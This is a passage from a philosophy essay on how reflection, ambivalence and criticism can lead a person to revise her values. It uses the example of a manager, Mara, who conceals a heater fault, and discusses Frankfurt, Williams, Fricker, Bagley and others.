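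This is much the same trap as Mara's. Freivogel and Cacean suggest that an agent who makes one change at a time can miss sensible revisions when an argument has more than one premise, since she may need to change several things at once. Even the wide search sometimes gets stuck, because the agent revises her theory and her commitments in turn rather than together. But when systematicity had more weight than account, one of the one-sentence versions found best-scoring states as often as the wide-search versions did.

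Searching more widely soon becomes impossible. The largest topics in these runs had nine sentences and their negations. A reconstruction of one well-known article on the trolley problem needs 25, which gives roughly 850 billion possible sets of commitments to compare at a single step. A person could in principle consider all her commitments together, but nobody with an ordinary number of them could do it by checking every combination.

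In 2023 Freivogel used the original model to study whether reflection leads people to agree. He generated 13,000 sets of logical relations among seven sentences and assigned each set two agents with random initial commitments. About half of the 26,000 agents could reach at least one full equilibrium, and about three-quarters of those could reach only one. In 2,444 pairs, each agent could reach only one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs, or about 27 per cent, both agents reached the same one. Reflection also made some agents' views compatible without making them identical. Among the pairs that could reach full equilibria, 7 per cent had started with views they could combine without contradiction, but 31 per cent of the resulting pairs of equilibria could be combined.

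Freivogel also took 30 sets of logical relations and tried every possible starting view, 2,186 for each set. Typically, about 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only about 22 different ones. So most views do not survive reflection in the model. But for all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another. A single starting view led to equilibria on both sides of every sentence in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

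In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which every agent is certain to reach an equilibrium. They too found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

These models are weak evidence about actual people. Their sentences have no content, the agents in Freivogel's runs never talk to each other, and agents in the original model hold all their commitments equally firmly. If the sentences were about burns and recalls, and the agents had human feelings, they might agree more often. Still, the models make it harder to assume that careful reflection must lead people to the same views. They also allow for Wholehearted Mara. Beisbart and colleagues prove that for every best-scoring state, there is some set of initial commitments from which an agent can reach it. If Mara starts in such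 a state, no revision will raise her score.

### Several idealised selves

A person who can't complete all this reflection might still try to be guided by where it would take her. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) discusses a popular view of this kind, which he calls "idealizing subjectivism": what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. He says that this has been something like his best guess about metaethics, but that several problems with it bother him, including indeterminacy.

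There are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values. If the Mara who began with the complaints file and the Mara who began with her father's letters disagree about the fault, the instruction to follow her idealised self does not settle which one she should follow. She can choose between them only by her current values, the same values she wanted her idealised self to check.

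Someone who holds the view could treat such disagreements as indeterminate, as Gamester does, but how much guidance Mara would then have left is an empirical question. Carlsmith thinks that without some strong empirical assumptions, idealisation cannot supply a privileged and authoritative standard of value, even a subjective one.

He keeps a more modest view, in which people can still be wrong about how to get what they value and can choose how much authority to give the conclusions of a hypothetical self. But he argues that people can't go on forever trying to approximate who they would become under ideal conditions, and that they have to actively create themselves, often now.

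This advice suits a person whose possible endpoints are tied. It would be bad for the Mara with a mild concern for her customers, who has a better view available and might mistake being stuck for having a free choice. But if Mara has compared whole sets of commitments as well as she can and still finds two that suit her equally, another month of reflection may only add another idealised Mara's opinion about the fault, and the actual Mara would still have to decide how much that opinion should count.

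## How ambivalence makes revision possible

The Mara who gets stuck short of her own best view cares only mildly about her customers. If she cared more, she might reach that view alone, though she would first have to spend some time seriously at odds with herself. A person is ambivalent when she has opposed commitments that are both her own. Frankfurt considers ambivalence a defect of the will, but people may need it to correct their values.

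### Ambivalence and its neighbours

In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett define someone as ambivalent about eating an éclair if she wants to eat it because it is delicious, wants not to eat it because it is unhealthy, and does not judge either to be better. People often use the word for almost the opposite condition, as when they say they are "ambivalent" about a film because they don't much care whether they see it.

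Ambivalence differs from indecision because it can persist after a decision. Someone ambivalent about eating an éclair could flip a coin, eat it, and be as ambivalent as before. A person can also be undecided without being ambivalent. Swindell (2010), in *Ambivalence*, imagines someone who has to spend the day at either the beach or the park and feels no pull towards either.

Swindell treats ambivalence as a condition of the will that typically makes a person feel torn, but someone can feel torn without being ambivalent. A recovering addict, for example, may feel torn although he has firmly sided against the drug. If he gives in, he shows weakness of will, because he acts against a choice he has already made.

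But the line between ambivalence and weakness of will is not sharp. Swindell describes John, who is engaged to Chris and has a young child with him or her, but feels called to become a priest. John commits himself to his family and stops himself looking at websites for priests, but he still feels the calling when he drives past a church. Swindell calls this "residual" ambivalence. If John left his family to become a priest, he would be weak-willed, even though the desire he acted on was his own.

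Feldman and Hazlett would presumably say that John stopped being ambivalent once he judged that staying was better. Swindell's broader usage is more helpful for understanding revision, because John still has a commitment that could lead him to reconsider. Divided Mara is in much the same position. She has put the firm first and is hiding the fault, but she still cares about the people who bought the heaters.

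### Frankfurt's case for a united will

In the 2004 lectures, Frankfurt describes ambivalence as one of the drawbacks of being able to step back from our own motives. When we do, we may dislike what we see or not know which motives we want to act on. He thinks this is too common to count as an illness except in extreme cases, but says it can be seriously disabling. In an earlier essay that Swindell quotes, he calls ambivalence "a disease of the will".

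One of Frankfurt's complaints is that an ambivalent person cannot settle what to do. She doesn't prefer either option, nor does she like them equally, so her will cannot guide her choice. He also thinks she defeats herself, because whatever she does goes against something she stands for. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must either kill his daughter or fail his army. Frankfurt says that Agamemnon has to betray himself, and that in a sense the man he had been no longer exists afterwards.

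The first complaint seems overstated. Although Mara is divided, she answers letters, signs invoices and hides the fault every working day. She lacks a choice that all her concerns support, and she might still lack one after thinking about it as well as anyone could.

The second complaint is right that she will lose something, but only because she can't fully protect both the firm and its customers. She could avoid the loss by ceasing to care about the customers, much as a person could avoid grief by ceasing to love his friends. Velleman points out in *Identification and Identity* (2001) that Agamemnon's wife later murders him, and that the legend would lose much of its power if he were not the man who had killed their daughter.

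Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* quotes Frankfurt's concession that in some circumstances it is only reasonable for a person to be drawn in several directions at once. Frankfurt still denies that ambivalence is ever desirable for its own sake, but it could be very useful even if he is right.

### Expelling the other side

A person can be wholehearted in Frankfurt's sense and still feel opposed desires, as long as she sides with one and disowns the other. Velleman thinks this cure for ambivalence resembles the illness of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father.

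The Rat Man kept having thoughts of harm coming to his father, but he insisted they were only "trains of thought", not wishes. He directed his hostility at himself and at other people instead, including Freud. His symptoms often involved doing something and then undoing it. On Velleman's reading, he fell ill from trying to keep his hatred separate from his love. If he had admitted the hatred, his love could have modified it.

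Velleman suspects that wholeheartedness attracts us partly because we are afraid of our own emotions. Someone who fears what her anger might do can find it comforting to think that her love is her real self and the anger an intruder. He compares this to Jean-Paul Sartre's café waiter, who plays at being only a waiter. Mara might likewise play at being only a manager.

Velleman grants that Frankfurt does not recommend repression. On Frankfurt's view, the Rat Man should have consciously rejected his hatred instead of hiding it from himself. This difference seems more important than Velleman allows. An unwilling addict can consciously reject his craving, and it is hard to see why he should accept it as part of himself. One case history is also weak evidence about what rejecting an emotion does to people in general. Davenport (2015), in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, replies that criticism of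 this kind misses the most convincing version of Frankfurt's view, but he agrees that Frankfurt is unclear about how wholeheartedness differs from repression.

Velleman is most convincing when the rejected attitude responds to something the person has reason to mind. Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, argues that an important kind of forgiveness is inherently ambivalent, whether a person is forgiving someone else or herself. This is plausible, since someone who forgives a serious injury may still mind it, and if she stopped minding altogether, she might just have forgotten it.

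Divided Mara behaves somewhat like the Rat Man when she labels the complaints "legal correspondence". She knows roughly what is in them but has separated that knowledge from what it means to her. If she completely expelled her concern for the customers, she would have a united will, but she would also lose the part of her outlook most likely to correct the rest.

### Good reasons on both sides

Feldman and Hazlett defend ambivalence as a fitting response to things that are both good and bad. Their main example is a person deciding whether to have a child. She wants to care for someone from the start of their life, but she also wants to sleep through the night and worries about how climate change will affect the child. She may have considered all this carefully and still not judge either choice better.

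The argument for ambivalence depends on a contrast between truth and goodness. A statement and its negation can't both be true, but it can be good in some respects that something happens and good in other respects that it doesn't. Another premise is that it is fitting to desire whatever is good. So when both outcomes are good in some respect, it is fitting to have inconsistent desires.

Feldman and Hazlett distinguish this defence of ambivalence from Patricia Greenspan's earlier one. Greenspan holds that an emotion can be appropriate if there are adequate reasons for it, whatever the reasons against it, whereas a judgment must take all the evidence into account. Feldman and Hazlett object that this makes the ambivalent person seem to consider only half the reasons at a time, when she may be torn because she sees all of them.

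Their argument also casts doubt on some kinds of wholeheartedness. If Mara ordered the recall and then felt nothing for the workers who lost their jobs, her peace of mind would suggest that she had lost sight of something that made the choice hard. But a person who feels the pull of both sides still has to act, and it can be fitting to regret a choice without having any reason to reverse it.

Feldman and Hazlett's claim about goodness is, as they say, neutral between realism and anti-realism, but what it implies about Mara depends on which view is right. If burns are bad regardless of what anyone cares about, Wholehearted Mara's untroubled devotion fits the facts poorly. If they are bad for her only in relation to what she cares about, her devotion fits perfectly, and only Divided Mara has reason to be torn. For an anti-realist, then, the argument defends people who are already ambivalent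 but does not show that anyone else should be.

In *In Defense of Ambivalence*, Feldman and Hazlett argue instead that ambivalence can be good for the person who has it. Sergio enjoys being with his boyfriend David but is troubled that David has no interest in ideas. If becoming wholehearted meant leaving David and being miserably lonely, Sergio would be better off ambivalent. Feldman and Hazlett think such cases are common. One could answer that Sergio would be even better off if he loved David without reservations. Either way, the argument is about wellbeing. Divided Mara might sleep much better if she stopped caring about the burns, but better sleep would not make her hardening a correction.

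### Living on both sides

The most radical defence of ambivalence is Gunnarsson's *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (2014), which discusses the film *Donnie Brasco*. In the film, an FBI agent infiltrates the Mafia as Donnie Brasco, becomes close friends with one of its members and starts to enjoy the criminal life. Gunnarsson goes beyond the film and imagines that Brasco values both lives and, taking all his judgments and emotions into account, cannot conclude that either is better or that they are equally good. The conflict is especially severe because each life undermines what the other promotes.

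Gunnarsson distinguishes five ways in which Brasco could respond:

| Response | What Brasco does |
|---|---|
| Rejection | He chooses one life, and the attractions of the other no longer count for him. |
| Transformation | He finds a third way of life that keeps some of the excitement but mostly stays within the law, and what it leaves out no longer counts. |
| Residual ambivalence | He chooses one life or the compromise but feels what he gave up as a loss. |
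| Division | He lives both lives separately and stops asking which is better. |
| Radical ambivalence | He lives both lives separately and keeps asking which is better. |

Gunnarsson argues that radical ambivalence is sometimes the only way for such a person to be true to himself. If Brasco rejects either life or settles for a compromise, he gives up part of who he currently is. If he divides himself, he abandons a question that matters to him. Radical ambivalence does not have to make him ineffective, either. He could be a policeman in Berlin during the week and a criminal in New York at weekends, and when he saw a crime on duty, he could stop deliberating and make the arrest. He might also learn from trying both lives, though he knows that if he ever settles the question, he will condemn some of what he did.

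This is a good reply to the charge that an ambivalent person cannot act decisively, but a weaker defence of how Brasco lives. Gunnarsson limits the argument to being true to oneself and leaves open whether radical ambivalence is moral, rational or part of a good life, questions that would matter more to the people Brasco robs at weekends.

Staying true to one's current self also seems a poor guide to revising one's values. By that standard, Wholehearted Mara should stay exactly as she is, since any concern for the customers would be foreign to her. Brasco continues to investigate his uncertainty, which seems to be the part of the example worth keeping. Divided Mara could do the same without leading a double life.

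One can also argue that a person can be both ambivalent and wholehearted. A surgeon may be devoted to both her patients and her children, resent each for the time they take from the other, and not want to care less about either. She could understand this conflict as a lasting part of her life, and it would harm her only if she broke down under it.

Many people probably live like this, which shows that a divided will can be fairly stable. But the surgeon is unlikely to revise her values, because she sees the conflict as a question of how to spend her time. Divided Mara could likewise think of herself as a woman who loves her firm and feels for her customers, and go on hiding the fault for years. Her concern for her customers threatens her loyalty only if she lets it lead her to ask whether the firm deserves so much of her.

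### Questioning one commitment from another

Unlike Wholehearted Mara, Divided Mara can question her loyalty from outside it. She can ask how it affects the people with the heaters, and the answer matters to her because she cares about them.

Her concern gives her a motive to open the complaints file and a standard by which her loyalty can count as excessive. It would also give her something to live by if her loyalty weakened. Someone whose only commitment is in doubt may hold on to it because she can't imagine what she would do without it.

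She relies on her concern while she questions her loyalty, and she can later do the reverse, so she doesn't need a neutral standpoint. The sailors on Neurath's boat similarly rely on the rest of the ship while they replace one beam.

Ambivalence may also be how people acquire values they do not yet fully have. *Can Aspirants Love Themselves?* (Payne, 2026) discusses Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, the process of growing out of one set of values and into another. On this account, aspirants have to work through conflicts between their old and new values, so they are not wholehearted. Payne thinks this challenges Frankfurt's view that loving oneself involves loving other things wholeheartedly, because trying to become a better person looks like a way of loving oneself. Abramson and Leite reject Frankfurt's requirement and hold that a person can love herself well while fundamentally ambivalent,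 provided she accepts herself.

### Huckleberry Finn

Like Lord Fawn, Huck in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* finds he cannot do what he has decided to do. Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes, as he was taught as a child, that helping Jim is stealing from Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm.

Huck sets off in a canoe to report Jim. But when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he can't bring himself to tell them, and says the man is white. He puts this down to weakness. Later he writes to Miss Watson, telling her where Jim is, and feels washed clean of sin. Then he remembers how Jim used to stand watch for him so he could go on sleeping. He says, "All right, then, I'll go to hell," and tears up the letter.

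On the river, Huck looks weak-willed, because he acts out of sympathy and against his own decision. By the time he tears up the letter, he is better described as ambivalent, because he chooses to stand by a friendship he treasures while still believing that he ought to give Jim up.

His sympathy gives him a basis for questioning what he learned as a child, but he hardly uses it. He never seriously asks whether the people who call this stealing could be wrong. He concludes only that he is wicked, so he acts better than his principles without correcting them.

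To correct his values, Huck would have to treat what he has learned on the raft as evidence. He has noticed, to his surprise, that Jim misses his wife and children as much as white people miss theirs. He also thinks that Jim's children belong to a man who has done Huck no harm. If he compared these thoughts, he might ask why that man's claim to the children should count for more than their father's. He could ask this using his own observations and sense of fairness, without having met an abolitionist.

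### How strong the second commitment must be

The calculation about Mara's three commitments shows why having a second commitment may not be enough. When *c*, the weight of her concern for the customers, was 0.5, she could not reach her best view one step at a time. The table below extends the calculation to higher values of *c*.

| Commitments dropped | c = 0.5 | c = 2 | c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
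| None | 1.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| One | −1.5 | −3 | −3.5 |
| Two | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| All three | 4.5 | 9 | 10.5 |

With *c* at 2.5, every step raises her score. Suppose she starts by asking whether secrecy is acceptable. Her other two commitments still support it, but her concern now outweighs their support, so she drops it. Dropping the next commitment is easier because secrecy no longer supports it, and dropping the last is easier still. She can make all three changes alone, testing one commitment at a time.

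Only the first step is difficult. Dropping one commitment takes her score from 3 − 3*c* to −1 − *c*, a change of 2*c* − 4, which is positive only if *c* is greater than 2. At exactly 2, she has no reason either to take the first step or to refuse it. When *c* is between 0 and 2, dropping all three would leave her better off by her own standards, but the first step would lower her score.

The figure of 2 depends on how the illustration weighs coherence and has no wider significance. More generally, the more firmly a person's commitments support each other, the more she must care about something else before she can begin to revise them on her own. If Mara felt only a faint unease about the customers, she would be uncomfortable but would not begin to revise her commitments.

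### When settling the conflict is a correction

Huck could also have ended his conflict by posting the letter, and he felt better as soon as he had written it. Divided Mara could end hers by hardening. So not every way of becoming less divided can count as a correction. Otherwise, ambivalence would lead to improvement no matter what a person decided.

The direction of the change does not show whether it is a correction either, at least for an anti-realist. If Mara's concern were based on a false report that the heaters had burned dozens of children, she would be correcting herself by checking the report and worrying less.

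It seems more useful to ask what each outcome depends on. Huck's relief at having written the letter lasts only until he thinks about Jim. Mara's hardening may similarly depend on keeping the complaints file shut, and she already thinks managers who ignore evidence decide badly. An outcome she can maintain only by avoiding something she admits she should look at fails by the standards she holds both before and after the change. If she opens the file, thinks about the people in it, looks just as carefully at what a recall would do to her workers, and then settles on disclosure, she has a much better claim to have corrected herself.

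The illustration gives a simple version of this asymmetry. With *c* at 0.5, resuming all three commitments would lower Mara's score by as much as dropping them had raised it. The two changes might bring equal relief, but only dropping the commitments is an improvement by her own standard.

Sometimes a person could settle permanently on either side, and both outcomes would pass the test. Her ambivalence then gives her a choice, but whichever side she chooses, she can't claim to have discovered that the other was a mistake. She may still have corrected a smaller mistake, such as her earlier belief that the other side had no merit.

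### What ambivalence costs

Ambivalence can stop people from choosing at all. Swindell describes Mr X, a 70-year-old man who was on a ventilator and paralysed from the neck down after a car accident. He wanted to live, but he also wanted not to live like that, and no compromise was available. His family, his doctors and an ethicist talked with him for weeks, but he could not decide which desire he wanted to act on.

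Paralysis is worse when doing nothing favours one side. If Mara can't decide whether to disclose the fault, the heaters stay in people's houses, and her customers are no better off than if she had decided to hide it. The delay may also wear her down. Frankfurt is surely right that being divided is often painful, and a person in pain has a motive to end the conflict as quickly as possible. Mara would probably do that by no longer thinking about the customers.

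Ambivalence can also leave a person open to bad influence. Someone with commitments on both sides has a motive to look for evidence on both, so she might weigh it more evenly than other people do. But she might also be easier to sway. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and the answer may vary from case to case.

Velleman's *From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy* reviews experiments that suggest one way of pushing her, though they were not about ambivalence. In 1975 Miller, Brickman and Bolen repeatedly told some schoolchildren that they were tidy and others that they ought to be. Both groups littered less, but the effect was larger and lasted longer among the children told that they were tidy.

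In 1980 Grusec and Redler got children to give some marbles they had won to poor children. They then praised some of the children for this and told others that it showed they liked helping people. Both messages led eight-year-olds to give away more marbles, but only the second led them to give away more of their coloured pencils as well. The two messages worked equally well on ten-year-olds, and neither affected children of five and six.

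Velleman takes such results to suggest that people tend to act in line with what they believe about their own motives. He admits that the children may simply have wanted to live up to a flattering description. That explanation fits less well with a 1974 experiment in which Zillman, Johnson and Day had someone anger their subjects, who then exercised hard. Those who had to wait longer to retaliate did so more intensely, apparently because they mistook the lingering effects of exercise for anger.

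If people have this tendency, Divided Mara is more exposed to it than Wholehearted Mara. A lawyer could tell her she has always been a fighter for her family, and a burned customer could tell her she is honest at heart. Each description would fit something in her, and she might come to act on whichever she heard more often.

Such a push can also have lasting effects. Suppose Mara has dropped all three commitments, with *c* back at 0.5, and then has a terrible week in which the bank threatens to call in the firm's loan and everyone around her calls sympathy a luxury. If this drives *c* down to −2.5, she will take up all three commitments again, one at a time, and each step will seem to her an improvement. When the week is over and *c* returns to 0.5, she will keep all three, because dropping any one of them would again lower her score.

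## How a critic can give someone a reason

If the people around Mara keep calling sympathy a luxury, they may change what she does without giving her any reason to change it. A burned customer who writes to accuse her presumably hopes to give her a reason. But if all her reasons depend on what she already cares about, it is hard to see how he could give her a new one. If her values already count against hiding the fault, he can only remind her of that, and otherwise he can only pressure her.

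The puzzle arises from the view, associated above all with Bernard Williams, that a person's reasons depend on her own motives. But Williams also thought that people could come to have very different motives from the ones they started with, sometimes with other people's help.

### Internal reasons

Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, distinguishes two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if doing it would serve some motive she has. On the external reading, it can be true whatever her motives are. For Williams, motives include desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation, and they need not be selfish.

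People can be wrong about their internal reasons. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin. He believes he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. A person can also have a reason without knowing it. If Divided Mara thinks the fault causes a red mark at worst, but it actually scars people, she has a reason to disclose it that she doesn't know about.

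To argue that all reasons are internal, Williams uses a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family would still say that there is a reason for him to do so. Williams replies roughly as follows:

1. A reason must be something a person could act on, so it must be able to help explain what he does.
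2. The family's claim is supposed to be true even while Owen has no wish to enlist. Its truth therefore can't explain his enlisting unless he comes to believe it.
3. If he came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, he would then have a motive to enlist, and the internal claim would be true of him too.
4. So his family have to show that he could reach this belief by reasoning correctly, since a rousing speech might produce it whether or not it was true.
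5. If he could reason his way there from his present motives, he had an internal reason all along. If he couldn't, he has nothing to reason from.

A realist could reject the last step by saying that some shock might make Owen see a reason that had been there all along, even though no reasoning would have led him to it. An anti-realist who ties a person's reasons to their own standpoint can't say this.

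### How far deliberation can go

In later work, Williams said that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from her motives. Such a route can involve much more than finding means to ends. She might see that she can satisfy two aims by pursuing one first, or decide which of them matters more to her. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may have to work out what would count as entertaining. She may also imagine an outcome more concretely and stop wanting it, or start wanting something new. Williams says that people can do this by themselves or with "the persuasions of others", so on his view persuasion can be part of deliberation.

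He also accepts that reasoning shades into inspiration and even conversion. This creates a difficulty, which *Properly Proleptic Blame* (Bagley 2017) illustrates with an example from Michael Smith. Suppose you immediately want whatever you imagine. You imagine a lawn with exactly 1,346,117 blades of grass, so you want one. It would be odd to say that you had a reason to create one all along.

Williams saw the difficulty and proposed a test involving a second person. A new conclusion can express reasons someone already had if a well-informed adviser could truthfully lead her to it, working from his best understanding of her wants and interests. Williams did not develop the test in detail, and it suits advisers better than critics. A customer who has been harmed writes on his own behalf, though what he writes may still be true and appeal to something Mara cares about.

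Bagley's own solution is that many values are vague and sound deliberation can make them more precise. Divided Mara believes in honest dealing and has never lied to a customer, but she may never have decided whether honest dealing also forbids keeping quiet about a fault. If both interpretations fit the rest of her values equally well, there is no fact yet about whether honesty gives her a reason to speak. Bagley thinks people usually settle such matters by reacting to particular cases and then finding a version of the value that fits, much as a painter may clarify what she wants to express while painting.

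A critic can therefore do more than remind or push Mara. He can also make her face a case and take a position on it. But if both positions are open to her and she decides that silence is honest enough, he can't correctly say that she has misread her values.

### What a critic can supply

In the simplest case, a critic offers a fact. Suppose one of the heaters burned the hand of Tom, an appliance repairman, and he writes to tell Divided Mara that a cheap metal guard would prevent the burns. She wants to protect both the firm and its customers, so she has a reason to send out guards, and on Williams's account she had it before she opened the letter. She could have learned about the guard from a laboratory report without being criticised. Tom's letter is a criticism because he also asks why nobody at the firm looked for a remedy. Mara could not have discovered the guard just by reflecting, but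 she could have asked an engineer, and reflection might have shown her why she hadn't.

Tom can also point out a conflict between things Mara already knows and values. Bagley's main example comes from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox refuses to let his wife Margaret's sister spend a night in one of his houses because the sister has had a lover. Henry was unfaithful to his first wife, and Margaret has forgiven him. "Do you see the connection?" she asks. Henry stammers that the two cases are different, then accuses her of blackmail.

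Tom might similarly remind Mara that she once dropped a valve supplier for hiding a defect, and told a trade magazine that such people belong in prison. She knew all of this and could have noticed the conflict without him, but she had a motive not to, while Tom has a motive to look for it. She might still reply that the supplier's defect was far more dangerous. If she would give that difference the same weight in other cases, the conflict is smaller than Tom thought.

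Sometimes a person has the facts but lacks a concept that would connect them. Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for the unfair disadvantage people suffer when their society lacks the concepts they need to make sense of their experience. Her best-known example is sexual harassment, which women experienced long before they had a name for it. They found it hard to protest something other people described as flirting.

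The person at fault may lack the concept too. *Minimalist Blame* (Fricker 2025) notes that "controlling" and "passive-aggressive" are fairly new labels for very old faults, which may have been harder to identify before. Suppose Mara's firm answers every complaint by suggesting that the customer put the heater in the wrong place. Mara thinks this is ordinary caution. Tom tells her that he spent weeks doubting his own memory, and that the word for what the firm did to him is "gaslighting". She can now see the firm's forty polite letters as a single practice and ask whether she wants any part in it.

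Mara might in principle have come up with the concept herself, since she signed the letters. But the letters were alike mainly in their effect on the people who received them, which she never saw. Fricker (2014), in *What's the Point of Blame?*, argues that we should not blame people for missing the moral significance of what they do if their culture gave them no means of grasping it. If Mara had never met the concept, Tom would have to explain it before he could fairly blame her for ignoring it.

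A critic can also give someone a more vivid view of the people she affects. Fricker takes a scene from Jane Austen's *Emma* as a model of good blame. At a picnic, Emma makes a cruel joke about Miss Bates, a talkative old friend of the family. When Mr Knightley reproaches her, Emma tries to laugh it off and says Miss Bates probably didn't understand. He tells her Miss Bates understood perfectly and has since praised Emma's patience with her. He admits that Miss Bates can be ridiculous, but says she is poor and will probably become poorer, and that other people will follow Emma's example. By the end Emma cannot understand how she could have been so cruel.

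Emma knew most of this already, but she had not considered it from Miss Bates's side. Mara could try to imagine Tom's side, and Williams would count this as deliberation. But an imagined Tom can say only what occurs to Mara, and she can stop imagining him when he becomes unpleasant. The real Tom might tell her that he minds the burn less than the letter saying it was his own fault.

### Questions from someone else

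Suppose Tom just asks Mara how many people the heater would have to burn before she told anyone. She has never asked herself this, finds she can't defend any number, and decides to disclose the fault. One might doubt that the decision is really hers, since she wouldn't have made it if Tom hadn't asked.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that a change of this kind can be a person's own. He fears that AI systems that help people make decisions could steer them on a huge scale by how they frame choices. He wants these systems to ask questions like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions about a subject but lets the student answer them differently from the tutor.

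Koralus's central example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. A person who accepts it may change her mind when she considers someone who looks at a stopped watch and happens to form a true belief about the time. Koralus holds that her new view is her own, whether she thought of the example herself or got it from a philosopher. His explanation is that people aim at "erotetic equilibrium", a state in which their judgments would survive an appropriate range of questions. They don't have to seek out questions, but they should respond to the ones that come up. On this account, if a question helps someone towards this state, the view she reaches is her own.

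Some questions do the opposite. Koralus imagines ordering dinner in a hurry from an app that asks whether he has seen what is most popular in his area. He might order the popular dish for fear of missing out, a reason he would not stand by if he thought about it. Similarly, if Tom rang Mara at two in the morning and asked whether she wanted to die in prison, she might confess out of panic without learning anything about her values.

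Koralus adds that the questioner must be trying to help the other person find a view that holds up. This requirement seems too strict for critics. Tom wants a recall and may not care whether Mara's judgments are in equilibrium. If her answer to his question would survive further questions, his motives don't seem to make it any less hers. His motives are more useful as a clue to which questions he has left out.

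Mara could ask herself any question that Tom could ask her, but she can't ask them all, and her commitments affect which ones occur to her. In the earlier calculation, the Mara with a mild concern for her customers was stuck because she could reach her best view only by dropping several commitments at once. Suppose Tom asks her what it would be like to run a firm that kept no secrets from its customers, looked after them and sometimes put them first. She could never check every combination of commitments, but she can compare the whole outlook Tom describes with her own and see that she prefers it. The change would be a correction by her own standards, one she might never have made without Tom.

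Koralus admits that people do not have to face every question. A scientist can do her work without first proving that no demon is deceiving her. Koralus largely leaves it to communities of inquirers to work out which questions matter, but this helps less when someone does not accept the community's answer. Wholehearted Mara, for example, may think she no more has to face "Why should only the firm matter?" than the scientist has to face the question about the demon.

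### Blame that creates a reason

Blame can work in several ways, depending on what the blamed person cares about. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, uses the example of a man who barges into his colleague's office without knocking. If he already values her privacy, her blame reminds him to be more careful. If he values it too little, or didn't realise that it was at stake, her blame may lead him to give it more weight or consider it in more situations. But he may not care about privacy at all.

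For cases like the last one, Williams described what he called a "proleptic mechanism" in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995). To treat someone proleptically is to treat her as if she already had a quality or a reason that she may acquire as a result. Suppose that Mara cares nothing for her customers but admires Tom and wants him to think well of her. Williams's mechanism would then work like this:

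1. Tom blames Mara, and so implies that she had a reason to warn him.
2. If all reasons are internal, this may be false, because nothing she cared about at the time would have led her to warn him.
3. But she wants the respect of people she respects, and Tom is one of them.
4. His blame shows her what he expects of her.
5. She now has a reason to warn the other customers, because she wants to do what people she respects expect.

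The blame does not change the past, so Tom's original claim may still be false. But Mara now has the kind of reason he assumed she already had.

The mechanism fails without the third step. If Mara despises Tom, his expectations give her no reason to meet them. Fricker's version doesn't assume that all reasons are internal, but it still requires the wrongdoer to want to be the sort of person the blamer respects. Tsai adds that wanting the respect of bystanders may be enough. Mara might care what other manufacturers think even if she doesn't care what Tom thinks. Tsai also worries that when blame succeeds between people with very different values, it begins to resemble manipulation or coercion.

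Bagley, following Pamela Hieronymi, objects that this gives the blamed person the wrong reason. Tom wants Mara to warn people because the heaters burn them, but she would be doing it to please Tom. She would be like a pupil who wears the school colours to avoid disappointing the star quarterback. Bagley points out that people often feel insulted when someone says, "If I knew it bothered you so much, I wouldn't have done it."

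Tsai concedes that this is second-best but thinks it may lead to something better. A child who shares her toys only to avoid punishment may get into the habit and later share because it is fair. This seems plausible for some people, but how often it happens is an empirical question. If Mara's motive never changed in this way, she would lose her reason to warn people as soon as she stopped admiring Tom.

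Mara may also respect Tom in a way that weakens the objection. If she only wants him to like her, his blame is an incentive, much like a fine. But if she trusts his judgment, his blame is also evidence, by a standard she already accepts, that she has overlooked something. That gives her a reason to find out what he sees in the burns that she doesn't. If she ends up caring about the burns, she can regard the change as a correction, and her new concern no longer depends on his approval.

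Something like this happens to Emma. Fricker grants that Emma's remorse is mixed up with her feelings for Knightley, and Emma soon dwells on his poor opinion of her, but she thinks of Miss Bates first. Her regard for Knightley helps her listen, but what he tells her is true whether or not she likes him.

Bagley doubts that a wish for respect can give someone a reason in this way. If she could already reach the reason by sound deliberation, her wish for respect is only an incentive to deliberate well, and a promise of ice cream might have worked too. If she couldn't reach it, the blame moves her as a bump on the head might. But Divided Mara may need just such an incentive to deliberate well, since she has had the complaints file in her office all along and has chosen not to open it.

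Bagley himself thinks blame makes most sense when the offender's values are unsettled. On this reading, Margaret's anger forces Henry to decide what his own affair implies about her sister's, and his existing values would have allowed him to decide either way. In the novel he decides against her. Bagley notes that Henry had just quarrelled with his driver and was probably hungry, and suggests that a different evening light might have made him really look at his wife. Bagley does not think we should assume that such influences distort a person's reasons. That may be right, but if Henry would answer differently after eating, his first answer hardly seems to have settled much.

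Fricker points out that the person blamed may also change the blamer's mind, for instance by persuading him that he has made too much of a small thing. Mara might tell Tom how many of her workers would lose their jobs in a recall, and he might then ask for guards and a public warning instead.

Mara can partly do without Tom here, because she can imagine his disapproval and act to avoid it. But she has to know him well enough to guess what he would disapprove of, and if she guesses wrong, only Tom can tell her.

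### Whether reasons can be private

All these routes start from something in Mara, even if it is only her admiration for Tom. Korsgaard argues that Tom can give her a reason just by talking to her. Korsgaard needs this argument to get from the value of Mara's own humanity to the claims of other people.

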